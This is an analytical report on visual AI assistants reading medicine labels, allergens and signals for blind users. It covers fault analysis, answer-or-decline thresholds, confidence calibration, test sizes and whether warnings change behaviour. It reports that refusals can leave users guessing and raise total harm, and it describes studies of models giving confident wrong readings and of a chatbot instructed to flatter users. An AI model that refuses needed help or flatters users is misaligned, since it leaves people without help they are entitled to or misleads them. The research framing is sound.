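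A random sample can easily miss rare requests. If one request in 10,000 concerns a methotrexate label, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. An assistant handling 25,000 descriptions a day, as Be My AI did during its trial, would get two or three such requests daily. A sample would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one, so searching the whole log for pharmacy labels makes more sense. Even a complete log omits the questions that people stopped asking after a refusal.

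Surveys can reveal uses that logs do not explain, though the answers may be too broad. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) reports a survey of 106 people with visual impairments, who described what AI could help them with and what problems they had met, then rated specific tasks. Common uses included choosing outfits, judging the consistency of food and identifying products for shopping or cooking. "Identifying products" could cover both a tin of soup and a bottle of drain cleaner. The reported problems are better leads, since they included wrong directions, misread signs and shadows mistaken for obstacles, and some respondents said that AI often failed to recognise hazards. A developer could ask respondents how they discovered each error and what they did next.

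To find known problems with similar devices, FDA suggests checking complaint files, its own database of device reports and newsletters from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and talking to training and sales staff. The equivalents for a visual assistant are support messages, user forums and the volunteers who take over when the AI fails. Near misses can reveal a high-consequence subtask without serious injury, as happened when a person in the survey by Garg and colleagues rang the pharmacy because a prescription was lasting too long. But a lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety because many misreadings go unnoticed.

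A developer can also work backwards from injuries. In fault tree analysis, the developer starts with a harmful event, lists what could cause it, and then lists what could lead to each of those causes. For "She takes methotrexate every day", the branches might be that she heard the wrong frequency, that she mistook the bottle for folic acid, or that she kept forgetting she had taken Monday's dose and took another. A wrong answer from the assistant could cause the first two, but reading the label correctly would not prevent the third. This approach suits a general assistant because people can ask it anything, but there are far fewer ways to be seriously injured at home, such as poisoning, burns, falls and allergic reactions.

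The FDA cautions that neither kind of analysis is enough, because real users often make errors that surprise the analysts. Watching people at home may uncover uses the team hasn't imagined. Developers of aids for blind people don't always involve them early. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of navigation aids in which only 39% of projects had included blind or low-vision people in the initial design.

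The list should also include tasks that the developer has told people not to do. IEC expects manufacturers to investigate unintended tasks that are reasonably foreseeable, and the survey by Garg and colleagues leaves little doubt that reading medicine labels is one. A notice telling people not to read prescriptions with the app does not remove that task from the analysis. IEC does class conscious disregard of safety information as "abnormal use", and IEC (2020) confirms that its process can identify the risks of abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them. But that category covers only behaviour beyond any further reasonable control through the design, and a developer who can change how the assistant answers still has plenty of control.

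### "Is this the one with the blue cap?"

Some dangerous requests don't mention medicine. Suppose the woman's daughter has told her that the methotrexate has a blue cap and the folic acid a white one. On Tuesday the woman holds up a bottle and asks, "Is this the one with the blue cap?" She is asking which medicine she is holding, but a filter that looks for drug names or doses would treat this as a question about colour. If the assistant wrongly answers that the cap is white, she takes methotrexate thinking it is folic acid.

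People can also choose a medicine by asking questions such as "Is this the same bottle as before?" or "Which one is on the left?" VisionPal did best on questions about visual features, but accuracy that is good enough for choosing a shirt may not be good enough for choosing a medicine. The developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a question is by the visual skill it needs. A better test is whether a different answer would change what the person swallows, injects, touches or walks into.

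The photo often reveals more about the task than the user's words do. If a pharmacy label is visible, the assistant has reason to treat a question about colour as a possible attempt to identify a medicine. This will sometimes be wrong, as when someone wants to know the colour of a tablecloth with a medicine bottle on it. The assistant could ask, "Are you using the cap to tell your medicines apart?" Asking that every time would be tiresome, but it seems reasonable when the question is about the bottle itself.

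### When the drug is unknown until the label is read

An assistant usually identifies the drug in a bottle from the same photo that it may misread. Suppose a developer has the assistant take extra care whenever it reads the name of a high-alert medicine, but it misreads 20 out of every 1,000 methotrexate labels as folic acid. It would take extra care with the 980 bottles it identified correctly but not with the other 20, because reading "folic acid" wouldn't trigger the safeguard.

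One solution is to judge the danger from something the assistant can recognise before it reads the drug's name. A pharmacy label, a blister pack or a syringe shows that the object may hold a dangerous medicine. The assistant can then assume the worst plausible drug until it has better evidence. If it reads "methotrexate", it should take more care. If it reads "folic acid", it should take less care only if evidence from outside the photo, such as a pharmacy record, justifies it.

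The burden falls on everyone with a harmless prescription. A person asking about folic acid would face the same precautions as a person asking about methotrexate, and most pharmacy bottles contain neither. How acceptable this is depends on the precautions. Hearing the name spelled out is a small nuisance, but a refusal could leave someone without their medicine.

### Four other cases

Food allergies show how much the danger can depend on the person. A wrong "no" to "Does this contain peanuts?" could kill someone with a severe allergy but would only be unpleasant for someone who dislikes peanuts. A single error is enough, and the person may not discover it until they react. A "no" also needs more evidence than a "yes", because the assistant can confirm peanuts from one visible word but needs the whole ingredient list and any "may contain" statement to rule them out. Asking what is in a tin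 can be an allergy question too, as it was for the woman whose assistant mistook pears for peaches.

With cleaning products, the danger may depend on something outside the photo. If the assistant says a bottle of bleach is washing-up liquid, the user might add it to a bucket that already contains an acidic descaler, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The smell might warn them, though by then they would be breathing the gas. Reading the product's name and reading its hazard warnings are therefore high-consequence subtasks, but reading its scent from the label is not. A developer who considered each photo separately would probably overlook this risk. They would find it by working backwards from "someone breathes in a toxic gas".

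A glucose meter is a medical device, and a phone that reads its display takes over the fifth of FDA's seven tasks. If a US meter shows 54 mg/dL, which is low, and the assistant reads 154, the user may inject insulin when she needs sugar, and could lose consciousness. Reading 154 as 54 might lead her to eat sugar she doesn't need, which is usually less urgent, so the direction of the error matters, as it does with a tablet's strength. She might notice symptoms, but low blood sugar can also cloud her judgement. She may take several readings a day, and because the number changes, unlike a pharmacy label, she can't check each new reading against one she already knows is right.

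Street crossings are the hardest case for a method based on misreadings. The assistant might read the signal correctly, but the answer could be out of date by the time the user steps off the kerb. To answer "Is it clear?", the assistant has to assess the signal, the traffic in each direction and any vehicle about to turn, and a mistake about any of them could be fatal. Even an accurate description of the far pavement can do harm, because someone listening to it may not hear an approaching car. Zandi and colleagues point out that canes and guide dogs leave a person's hearing free to follow the traffic, whereas a stream of audio notifications can measurably impair navigation. The analysis does mark the task as critical, but a team would find all the reasons only if it looked at the whole crossing as well as the accuracy of each answer.

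### Limits by topic, consequence or situation

Once a developer has listed the high-consequence subtasks, the assistant needs a way to recognise them. It could limit requests on a topic such as medicine, requests that could have serious consequences, or requests from users in a particular situation.

A limit by topic is the easiest to explain and test. Users can easily learn and plan around a rule like "This app doesn't read medicine labels." The rule doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement about each request, and it covers a bottle before anyone knows what is inside. But it would also stop the assistant from reading the expiry date on a vitamin bottle, and if it relied on the words of the request, it would allow the question about the blue cap. Topics can also be vague, as VisionPal's inconsistent treatment of sensitive letters showed.

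Limiting tasks by consequence best fits the purpose of the limit, which is to prevent injury. The assistant could read the pharmacy's phone number and the expiry date from a methotrexate label while taking more care with the drug's name, strength, number of tablets and frequency. People would keep most of the help they want, and the limit would also cover allergens and cleaning products without a separate rule for each. However, the assistant has to judge what might happen after it answers, often without knowing the drug, the allergy or what is already in the cleaning bucket. It could also treat two similar requests differently, and the user might not understand why.

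The argument for setting limits by situation is that some users are less able to notice a misreading. The same mistake is more dangerous for a blind woman living alone than for someone who can look at the bottle. A limit that ignored this would either burden people who can check or fail to protect those who can't. However, the assistant would have to know that she is blind, which she may not want to tell a general chatbot. The limit would also give her less information than a sighted person gets from the same product, even though she needs it more. Be My AI's testers objected to a similar limit on describing faces.

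Consequence is the best basis for choosing the subtasks, but topic works better as the trigger because a camera can recognise a pharmacy label more reliably than a model can predict an overdose. The user's situation should mainly be used to add help, and only when the user has volunteered the information. For example, if a user tells the app about a peanut allergy, it could check every ingredient list for peanuts. If a user says she is blind, it could read a medicine's strength aloud digit by digit and tell her how to photograph the back of the bottle.

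## How accurate a reading must be before the assistant should give it

The assistant may still be right to attempt a subtask marked as high-consequence. The woman with the two bottles has to decide which tablet to take, and she may choose worse without an answer. In 1970, Chow's work on pattern recognition, which includes reading printed characters, showed when a machine should decline to answer.

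### The answer-or-decline rule

Chow's rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from declining. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, a correct answer usually has zero loss, and the loss from declining lies between those of a correct answer and a wrong one. If declining had a greater loss than a wrong answer, the machine should always answer.

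A misread label does harm only if the user fails to notice in time, so the rule needs four quantities here:

- p, the chance that the reading is right
- u, the chance that an error goes unnoticed
- W, the harm of acting on a wrong reading
- D, the cost of declining

If the assistant answers, the reading is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the user misses the error with probability u. The average harm is therefore (1 − p)uW. Declining costs D. Answering is better when (1 − p)uW is less than D, which rearranges to:

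p > 1 − D/(uW)

In Chow's notation, the machine declines to answer when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less, where c is the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. Here c is D/(uW). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c can vary from case to case, as it must for an assistant that reads both pill bottles and cereal boxes.

The units of harm here are invented, and only their ratios matter. Suppose that taking the wrong strength does 1,000 units of harm (W), that the woman would miss half of all errors (u = 0.5), and that declining does 2 units (D), the trouble of ringing the pharmacy. Then D/(uW) is 2/500, or 0.004, so the assistant should answer only if the reading is more than 99.6% likely to be right. For the colour of a shirt, W might be 1 and D 0.2. If u is still 0.5, the reading need only be more than 60% likely to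 be right.

A single confidence threshold for the whole app would therefore fail some users. With a threshold of 60%, a borderline reading of the medicine label would cause 200 units of harm on average, while with a threshold of 99.6%, the assistant would not give a reading for most shirts.

The threshold also depends on how many errors the user can catch. A sighted user who glances at the bottle might catch 95% of them, which lowers u to 0.05 and the threshold to 96%. A sighted team that set the limit from its own experience would allow ten times as many errors as the blind woman's threshold does.

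### What the user does instead

D covers everything that follows from declining, including any mistake the user then makes without the assistant. Suppose the woman would guess if the assistant declined, her guess would be wrong 5% of the time, and she would be no better at noticing a wrong guess than a misreading. The guess adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 units to the 2 units of trouble, so D rises to 27 and the threshold falls to 94.6%.

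| What she does if the assistant declines | D | The reading must be more reliable than |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a second photo, which works | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| Rings the pharmacy and gets the right answer | 2 | 99.6% |
| Skips the tablet, with a one-in-ten chance of 50 units of harm | 7 | 98.6% |
| Guesses, and is wrong 5% of the time | 27 | 94.6% |

The last threshold is just below 95%, the accuracy of her own guess. An assistant has to be nearly perfect if the user could ask a pharmacist instead, but only about as accurate as her guess if guessing is the alternative.

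A refusal can therefore raise the total harm. Suppose 1,000 people in her position ask an assistant that reads strengths with 98% accuracy. If it answers, 20 hear a wrong strength and ten of them don't notice. If it refuses and they all guess, 50 guess wrong and 25 of them don't notice. The developer's incident log would still look better after the refusal, because the assistant would no longer be misreading anything.

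The guess may be less dangerous than this, because someone who knows she is guessing may be more careful than someone who has just heard a fluent answer. If she would fail to notice only a quarter of her wrong guesses, D is 14.5 and the threshold is 97.1%. Developers also can't tell which row of the table a user belongs to, so they need to find out what people do after a refusal before setting D.

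How the assistant declines also affects D. Several respondents in the survey by Garg and colleagues wanted guidance while framing the photo, since their tools gave feedback only afterwards. An instruction such as "Turn the bottle a little to the left" may lead to a usable second photo, whereas a user who gets only an error message may guess.

### Putting numbers on an injury

Many people will dislike a formula that weighs an overdose against a phone call, some for good reasons. Nobody can measure the harm of an overdose in units, and device regulators already distrust scores that multiply a guess about severity by a guess about probability. The threshold can also depend heavily on the guess for W. If the woman would ring the pharmacy, setting W at 100 gives a threshold of 96%, while setting it at 10,000 gives 99.96%, a hundredfold difference in the permitted error rate.

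A developer who leaves the numbers out still makes the trade-off. If a user would miss half of all errors and the assistant declines to give her a 99% reliable reading, the developer has in effect decided that declining harms her less than a two-hundredth as much as the injury would. Writing that decision down at least lets blind users dispute it.

The weight given to the injury, W, also matters much less when the alternative is a guess, because a wrong guess leads to the same injury. In that case, raising W from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the threshold only from 94.6% to just under 95%. The developer then needs to know how often people guess wrong, which is a question for research rather than a moral judgement.

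Another objection is that a company that supplies a false reading has helped to cause the injury, while a person who guesses after a refusal has made her own choice. A developer who accepts this could give harm from the assistant's misreadings twice the weight. If the person would otherwise guess, this raises the threshold to 97.3%, so the assistant would withhold a reading that is 97% likely to be right from someone whose guesses are right 95% of the time. That policy would produce ten more unnoticed errors per 1,000 requests, which is a lot of added risk to accept in order to limit the company's responsibility.

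Average harm also doesn't show who bears it. A single value of D applies equally to someone with a helpful neighbour and someone who has nobody else to ask.

### Why the confidence score has to be calibrated

The rule depends on p for the particular reading, which the assistant can only estimate. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the readings scored at 90% are correct. Suppose an assistant scores every strength at 99.7% but gets 3% of them wrong. All the readings pass the 99.6% threshold, and the average harm is 15 units, compared with 2 if the assistant had declined.

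*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable when a system has estimated its confidence from data, because such estimates are inexact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best balance between mistakes and refusals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A developer could similarly set a stricter threshold for curved bottles than for flat boxes.

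*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so the score doesn't have to be exact everywhere. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But if the threshold is 99.6%, the score has to distinguish readings that fail once in 200 from readings that fail once in 300.

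Calibration on average isn't enough either. If an assistant is right 97% of the time and always reports 97% confidence, its score is calibrated but doesn't show which readings are wrong. Selective answering, in which a system answers only the questions it scores highly, depends on good readings scoring higher than bad ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 readings are wrong and the assistant declines the 100 with the lowest scores. A good ranking might put 28 of the errors in that hundred, leaving two among the 900 answers, or 0.2%. A random ranking would remove about three errors and 97 correct readings, leaving the error rate at 3%.

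Two models with similar accuracy can differ in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, asked nine models whether things were visible in photographs and let them abstain. GPT-4o was right on 83% of the questions it answered and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 79%. GPT-4o's more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's were slightly less likely to be.

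### Whether models know when they can't read something

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), which tested seven current models, found that online services often shrink a large photo before the model receives it, so the detail the model needs may be lost. A typical phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels reaches Anthropic's Claude at 2,212 by 1,659. On an image of about the original size, capital letters had to be 6.5 to 8 pixels tall before two Claude models could read a printed code half the time. Letters on a medicine label would need to be larger, since half the time is not nearly often enough.

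When the codes were far too small, none of the seven models regularly claimed to have read them. The results with real photos were less reassuring. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects, then selected those that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from enlarged sections. Two Claude models and two of Google's Gemini models chose "not enough detail to tell" in about half of these cases. The Claude models gave a confident wrong answer in 5% and 9% of them, and the Gemini models did so in 43% and 48%.

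Vohra and Xu suspect that the difference between codes and photos comes mostly from the type of question. A model has to read a random code exactly, but it can always pick something plausible from a list of options. The strength on a medicine label is partly like both, because it is printed text with only a few likely values. In an example from Karamolegkou and colleagues, a model was asked what was written on a parcel and answered "Amazon", although the video didn't show enough to tell.

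A reliable low score is useful even if the assistant never refuses, because it can prompt a closer look. When Vohra and Xu had the Claude models re-examine a photo in sections only after an unsure reply, accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of what the models achieved by examining every photo that way. With Gemini, whose scores were less useful as a warning, accuracy fell 2.7 to 3.7 points short. Vohra and Xu tested the companies' smaller models and counted any score of 70 or more as confident, so the results don't show that any model can recognise a 99.6% reading.

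Small models that can run on a phone, and so keep the photo private, have done worse. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two of them on food photos degraded by blur, glare, poor light and other faults. In very poor light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing among the four options. Its stated confidence still averaged 87%.

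The probabilities that the same model assigned to its own words were more informative. In most conditions, a correct answer had a higher average probability than a wrong one more than nine times out of ten, but in very poor light this advantage nearly vanished. Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's scores using a formula fitted on other examples. It improved calibration in most conditions but made it worse in very poor light, where users would most need a warning. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model sees the image, instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

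Word probabilities aren't always informative, even in good conditions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence of another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was nearly constant at about 99.9% on a standard set of questions about photos. That model would answer every time under the rule for the pill bottle. A developer who rents a model may not get these probabilities at all, because companies' interfaces can withhold them (*SIEVES*, 2026).

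Developers can also give the model an option to decline, but the wording of that option affects how often the model chooses it. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) asked five small models to identify objects in simulated fog. At a visibility of about 8 metres, one model declined 85% of the time when the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but only 53% of the time when it read "I don't know". Another model chose the longer option for 96% of the clear photos, which would make it useless as an assistant.

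The type of question also mattered. When asked yes-or-no questions in the same fog, the four models that had been confident on clear images declined to answer at most a tenth of the time. In the thickest fog, three of them answered "No" to almost every question. A user who asks "Is this the methotrexate?" about an unreadable label might get the same confident "No".

The study closest to label reading is *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025), which tested two open models on text in photos, documents and videos. A decision counted as right if the model answered when its reading was correct or declined when the reading was wrong. When told to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, the models made the right decision only 43% and 50% of the time, because they hardly ever declined. The best method used probes, small classifiers trained to detect likely errors from a model's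 internal activity, and reached about 75%.

On the broadest of the four tests, the readings that the best probes let through were only about 78% accurate, still far below what a medicine label needs. Some probes also transferred poorly to new material. One that was trained on charts, maps and web pages made the right decision 54% of the time on other material, compared with 68% for a simpler method that compares five answers to the same question. But comparing answers can't catch a misreading that the model repeats every time.

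Training can make a model better at withholding only the characters it can't read. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used damaged images of identity cards, receipts and prescriptions, and rewarded a small model for copying characters a person could make out, even if blurred, and leaving a blank where nobody could. The model scored 58% on the paper's test, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, and read ordinary text about as well as before. Newer models have replaced both, but the training goal suits medicine labels. An assistant trained this way could tell the woman that the strength ends in "00 mg" and that it can't make out the first digit. She would know what to look for in a second photo, and she wouldn't be given an invented number.

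### How many faultless readings it takes

If confidence scores are unreliable, a developer can instead estimate p by measuring how often the assistant misreads each kind of label. Showing that the error rate is low enough takes more testing than one might expect.

Suppose the assistant's true error rate on some kind of label is e. The chance that it gets through n independent readings without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives approximately 3/n when e is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. After n readings without an error, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 0.4%, as the 99.6% threshold requires, the developer needs 3/0.004, or 750, readings without an error.

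After one error, the developer needs roughly 1,190 readings with no second error. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.3% is accurate enough to pass, but it has only about a one-in-ten chance of getting through 750 readings without a mistake. Small tests establish very little. Tripathi calculates that 20 right answers out of 21 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 77% to 99%.

The 750 readings also have to come from different labels. The assistant can misread the same label repeatedly, so 750 photos of one bottle show little about how well it reads others. Photos the assistant declines to read don't count toward the 750. If it declines a third of them, the developer needs 1,125 photos.

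The test has to cover each kind of label and photo for which the developer wants to claim this accuracy. Five kinds of label (blister packs, eye-drop bottles, insulin pens, printed boxes and pharmacy labels), each photographed in four ways (sharply, with blur, in poor light and with part of the text out of frame), make 20 combinations. At 750 readings per combination, the assistant has to complete 15,000 readings without an error. The developer has to repeat the test for a new model, and may have to repeat it when the service changes how it shrinks photos, which Vohra and Xu note can happen at any time.

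The model needs much less testing where users would realistically guess without it. About 56 readings without an error are enough to show that the error rate is below 5.4%, the limit implied by the 94.6% threshold. A developer with good evidence about what users do instead may therefore need far less evidence about the model.

A high average on a benchmark can't replace these tests. Suppose 95% of its photos are sharp, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 5% are blurred, with an error rate of 5%. The overall rate is about 0.35%, which is under the 0.4% limit, but the rate for blurred photos is more than 12 times the limit, and some people's photos are usually blurred. Benchmarks also usually give a misread expiry date the same weight as a misread dose, so an assistant can raise its average by improving on questions where a mistake wouldn't hurt anyone.

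## Whether usage restrictions change what people do

A developer whose assistant has not passed such tests can still release it and tell people not to rely on it for medicines. This restriction takes little effort and leaves the decision to the user, but it prevents injuries only if people learn about it and then act differently when they are holding a medicine bottle.

### What the makers forbid

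Be My Eyes has warned people about relying on Be My AI since the tool's trial in 2023. According to OpenAI, the company told testers and future users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking ingredient lists for allergens or crossing the street. OpenAI itself did not consider GPT-4V, the model behind the tool, "fit for performing any medical function". That summer, OpenAI had found questions about taking medicines in a sample of requests from other early users, so it knew people would ask them.

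The current restrictions are in Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect for new users on 12 February. Safety guidelines near the top forbid using Be My AI for any critical health or safety issue, and give "medication identification or dosing" as an example. Further down, users agree not to "rely on" Be My AI for medical issues "like reading a prescription dosage", or to find out whether food contains something they are allergic to. They also agree not to make it the "sole decision source" for an action that could cause harm.

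These rules differ in strictness. Under the safety guidelines, the woman with the two bottles can't ask Be My AI which bottle she is holding. Under the rule about reliance, she can ask but must not act on the answer without checking it. Under the rule about a sole source, she can act on the answer if something else supports it, such as the feel of the tablet.

Be My Eyes then strongly urges people who break the rules to have a human review the result before they decide what to do. The advice is sensible, and it shows that the company expects some users to ignore the ban. But users also agree not to use the service as a whole, including its volunteers, for any critical purpose that could affect their health or safety. Taken literally, the terms leave users no permitted way to get a medicine label read in the app.

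Apple's restriction is shorter and harder to find. In its May 2026 announcement, Apple promotes VoiceOver's descriptions of "scanned bills, personal records" and shows Magnifier finding the total on an energy bill. In a footnote, Apple warns against relying on either feature where someone could be harmed, in high-risk situations, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition. The footnote presumably covers the two bottles, since taking a tablet is treatment, but users have to infer this because it doesn't mention medicine labels.

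General chatbots have broader notices. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." (quoted in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). Microsoft states that Dragon Copilot, its assistant for clinicians, is neither a medical device nor a substitute for professional medical advice. Google and Meta have also warned users about relying on chatbots for medical advice. However, someone who wants to know what is printed on a bottle isn't asking for advice, and might reasonably decide that a notice about medical advice doesn't apply.

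Marketing can also work against a restriction. Be My Eyes promises "No more guessing" on the product page where it promotes Be My AI for reading labels. A blind person is much more likely to see that page than the terms.

### Who reads the terms

Few people read the terms they agree to. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but the students spent less than a minute on them on average, and nearly all missed a clause that gave away their first-born child as payment.

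Neither study was about blind people, who may read the terms more carefully because they depend on the tool, or may find a long legal document even more tiresome to hear than to skim. Be My Eyes put its safety guidelines ahead of most of the legal text and marks emphasised passages with asterisks so that screen reader users can recognise them, but these measures help only people who open the page.

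People can learn about a restriction without reading the terms, for instance from a message in the app, a friend or a newsletter. So the fact that few users read the terms doesn't prove that they are unaware of the restriction, but it does mean that a developer can't assume they know about it just because they pressed "Agree".

### What blind users say they do

The survey of 86 blind and low-vision AI users by Garg and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of reliance on AI despite warnings. Thirty-nine respondents would mostly or almost always use only AI to read a medicine label, and 32 would do so to check for allergens, although several AI tools carry warnings against such use. More than half also said they rarely or never checked AI's product information with a sighted person.

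The survey can't show whether the restrictions failed, because it had no comparison group without warnings. It found that 39 people relied on AI for medicine labels and 59 for food labels. Without warnings, the medicine figure might have been 60, or still 39. The gap of 20 could be the effect of warnings or of people's own sense that medicines are more dangerous.

The respondents were also describing what they would generally do, which may differ from what they did with a particular bottle. Someone who mostly relies on AI for medicine labels may use it to tell two familiar boxes apart but ring the pharmacy about anything new. The sample was also unusual, because Garg and colleagues recruited partly through two national organisations for blind people and more than 80% of the respondents had a degree.

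The answers about expiry dates suggest that warnings are not the main influence. Only 23 respondents would mostly rely on AI to check an expiry date, although a mistake there is usually less dangerous than a mistake about a dose. Expiry dates are often faint and hard to find, so people may be choosing AI based on how well it does a task rather than whether its makers permit it. Some respondents had become cautious after bad experiences. One had heard "completely different names of medicines" from those on the packet.

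An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer could randomly assign new users to receive either the usual terms alone or those terms plus a spoken notice about medicine labels, then ask both groups a month later what they did the last time they needed to identify a medicine. If 45% of one group and 35% of the other had relied on AI alone, the developer would need about 370 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 740 people is more than eight times the size of the survey, but small for an app with hundreds of thousands of users.

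The VisionPal diary study is sometimes closer to real behaviour, since it recorded what people asked. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told participants not to take critical decisions "based solely" on the AI, and participants still used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check for allergens. This doesn't show that they disobeyed, because "solely" allows users to act on an answer they have checked against something else, and a person who asks an AI to confirm a dose may already have a number in mind. The instruction was probably wiser than a ban, because people could follow it without giving up the tool. However, the app's records can't show whether they did follow it, since careful and careless users would ask the same question.

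### What warnings do in other fields

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combines 243 results from 66 articles on consumer product warnings. It separates labels meant to make people stop or reduce their use of a product from labels with instructions for safe use. The results are correlations (r), where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would be a perfect relationship.

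| What researchers measured | Labels to stop or cut down | Labels for safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Labels of the first kind affected what people noticed and remembered more than what they did. If two groups are the same size, only one has a label, and half of all the people comply, a correlation of 0.18 means that about 59% of those with the label comply, compared with 41% of those without it. A correlation of 0.39 means roughly 70% and 30%.

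A ban on using Be My AI for medicines resembles a label that tells people to stop using a product. Advice to have a human review the answer is more like a safe-use label, because the user can follow it and still benefit from the tool. The difference in the table therefore favours the advice over the ban. This evidence is only suggestive, because products with safe-use labels may differ in other ways from products people are told to stop using, and the people in these studies had different reasons to comply.

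### Disclaimers on AI answers

Trials with chatbots have found smaller and less consistent effects. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two difficult logic questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had made right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know the full context.

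On the logic questions, people rejected wrong advice 56% of the time with the disclaimer and 44% without it (p = 0.05, on the border of statistical significance). They accepted good advice 71% of the time with the disclaimer and 66% without it, so the disclaimer didn't make them more suspicious of good advice. On the jars, the disclaimer had no clear benefit. It made people less likely to adopt a bad estimate in full, but they also tended to adopt good ones less often, and the overall balance between the two did not significantly improve.

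If the result for logic questions carried over to medicine labels, 20 misreadings would lead to about nine wrong actions instead of 11. The reduction may be smaller, because participants in the trial had already worked out their own answer and could compare it with the advice. The woman with the two bottles is asking because she has nothing to compare. The advice on the logic questions was also wrong half the time, which gave the disclaimer some credibility. An assistant that reads 98% of labels correctly would attach the same disclaimer to 49 correct readings for every misreading. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. Participants in their trial had little chance to develop it, since each answered only four questions.

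A larger trial found that a warning can change what people think of an AI without changing its effect on them. For Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

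- that the chatbot was AI, not human
- that it was AI and might agree with them even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with a statement that this harms relationships and well-being

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than one who didn't about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Neither warning reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

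The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.15 standard deviations would be the smallest effect worth caring about, and the results for the explicit warnings are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2 in how far people felt they were in the right. Flattery also differs from a misread number, because a person may want to believe she was right in a quarrel but has no wish to believe that a bottle holds 5 mg tablets. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether notices that AI "may make mistakes" have the same weakness, but they did not test this.

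One of their possible explanations applies to medicine labels, though. People often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A user who has read hundreds of labels with her phone may agree that AI makes mistakes and still think she would notice them.

Medical chatbots offer more direct evidence, but it is weak. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to rate 15 chatbot answers about health problems, seven of which had a disclaimer. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to 88% for those without. The answers also differed in accuracy, tone and the seriousness of the problem, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. The 89% was for an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". Most participants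 recognised the advice as wrong, which is probably why they wanted a second opinion.

A disclaimer can even make a product seem more trustworthy. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, one person who tried voice assistants that gave medication advice liked the spoken disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another found the advice more credible without it, and most participants took it as a reminder to be careful, as its designers intended. A developer would have to test the wording with blind users to find out which reaction is most common among them.

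The other trials showed their warnings as on-screen text. A sighted person may have a fixed banner in view for the whole conversation, but a screen reader user may hear it once or not at all, depending on how the developer built the page.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Many chatbots have stopped adding disclaimers to their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports tests of models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "ask your doctor" didn't count.

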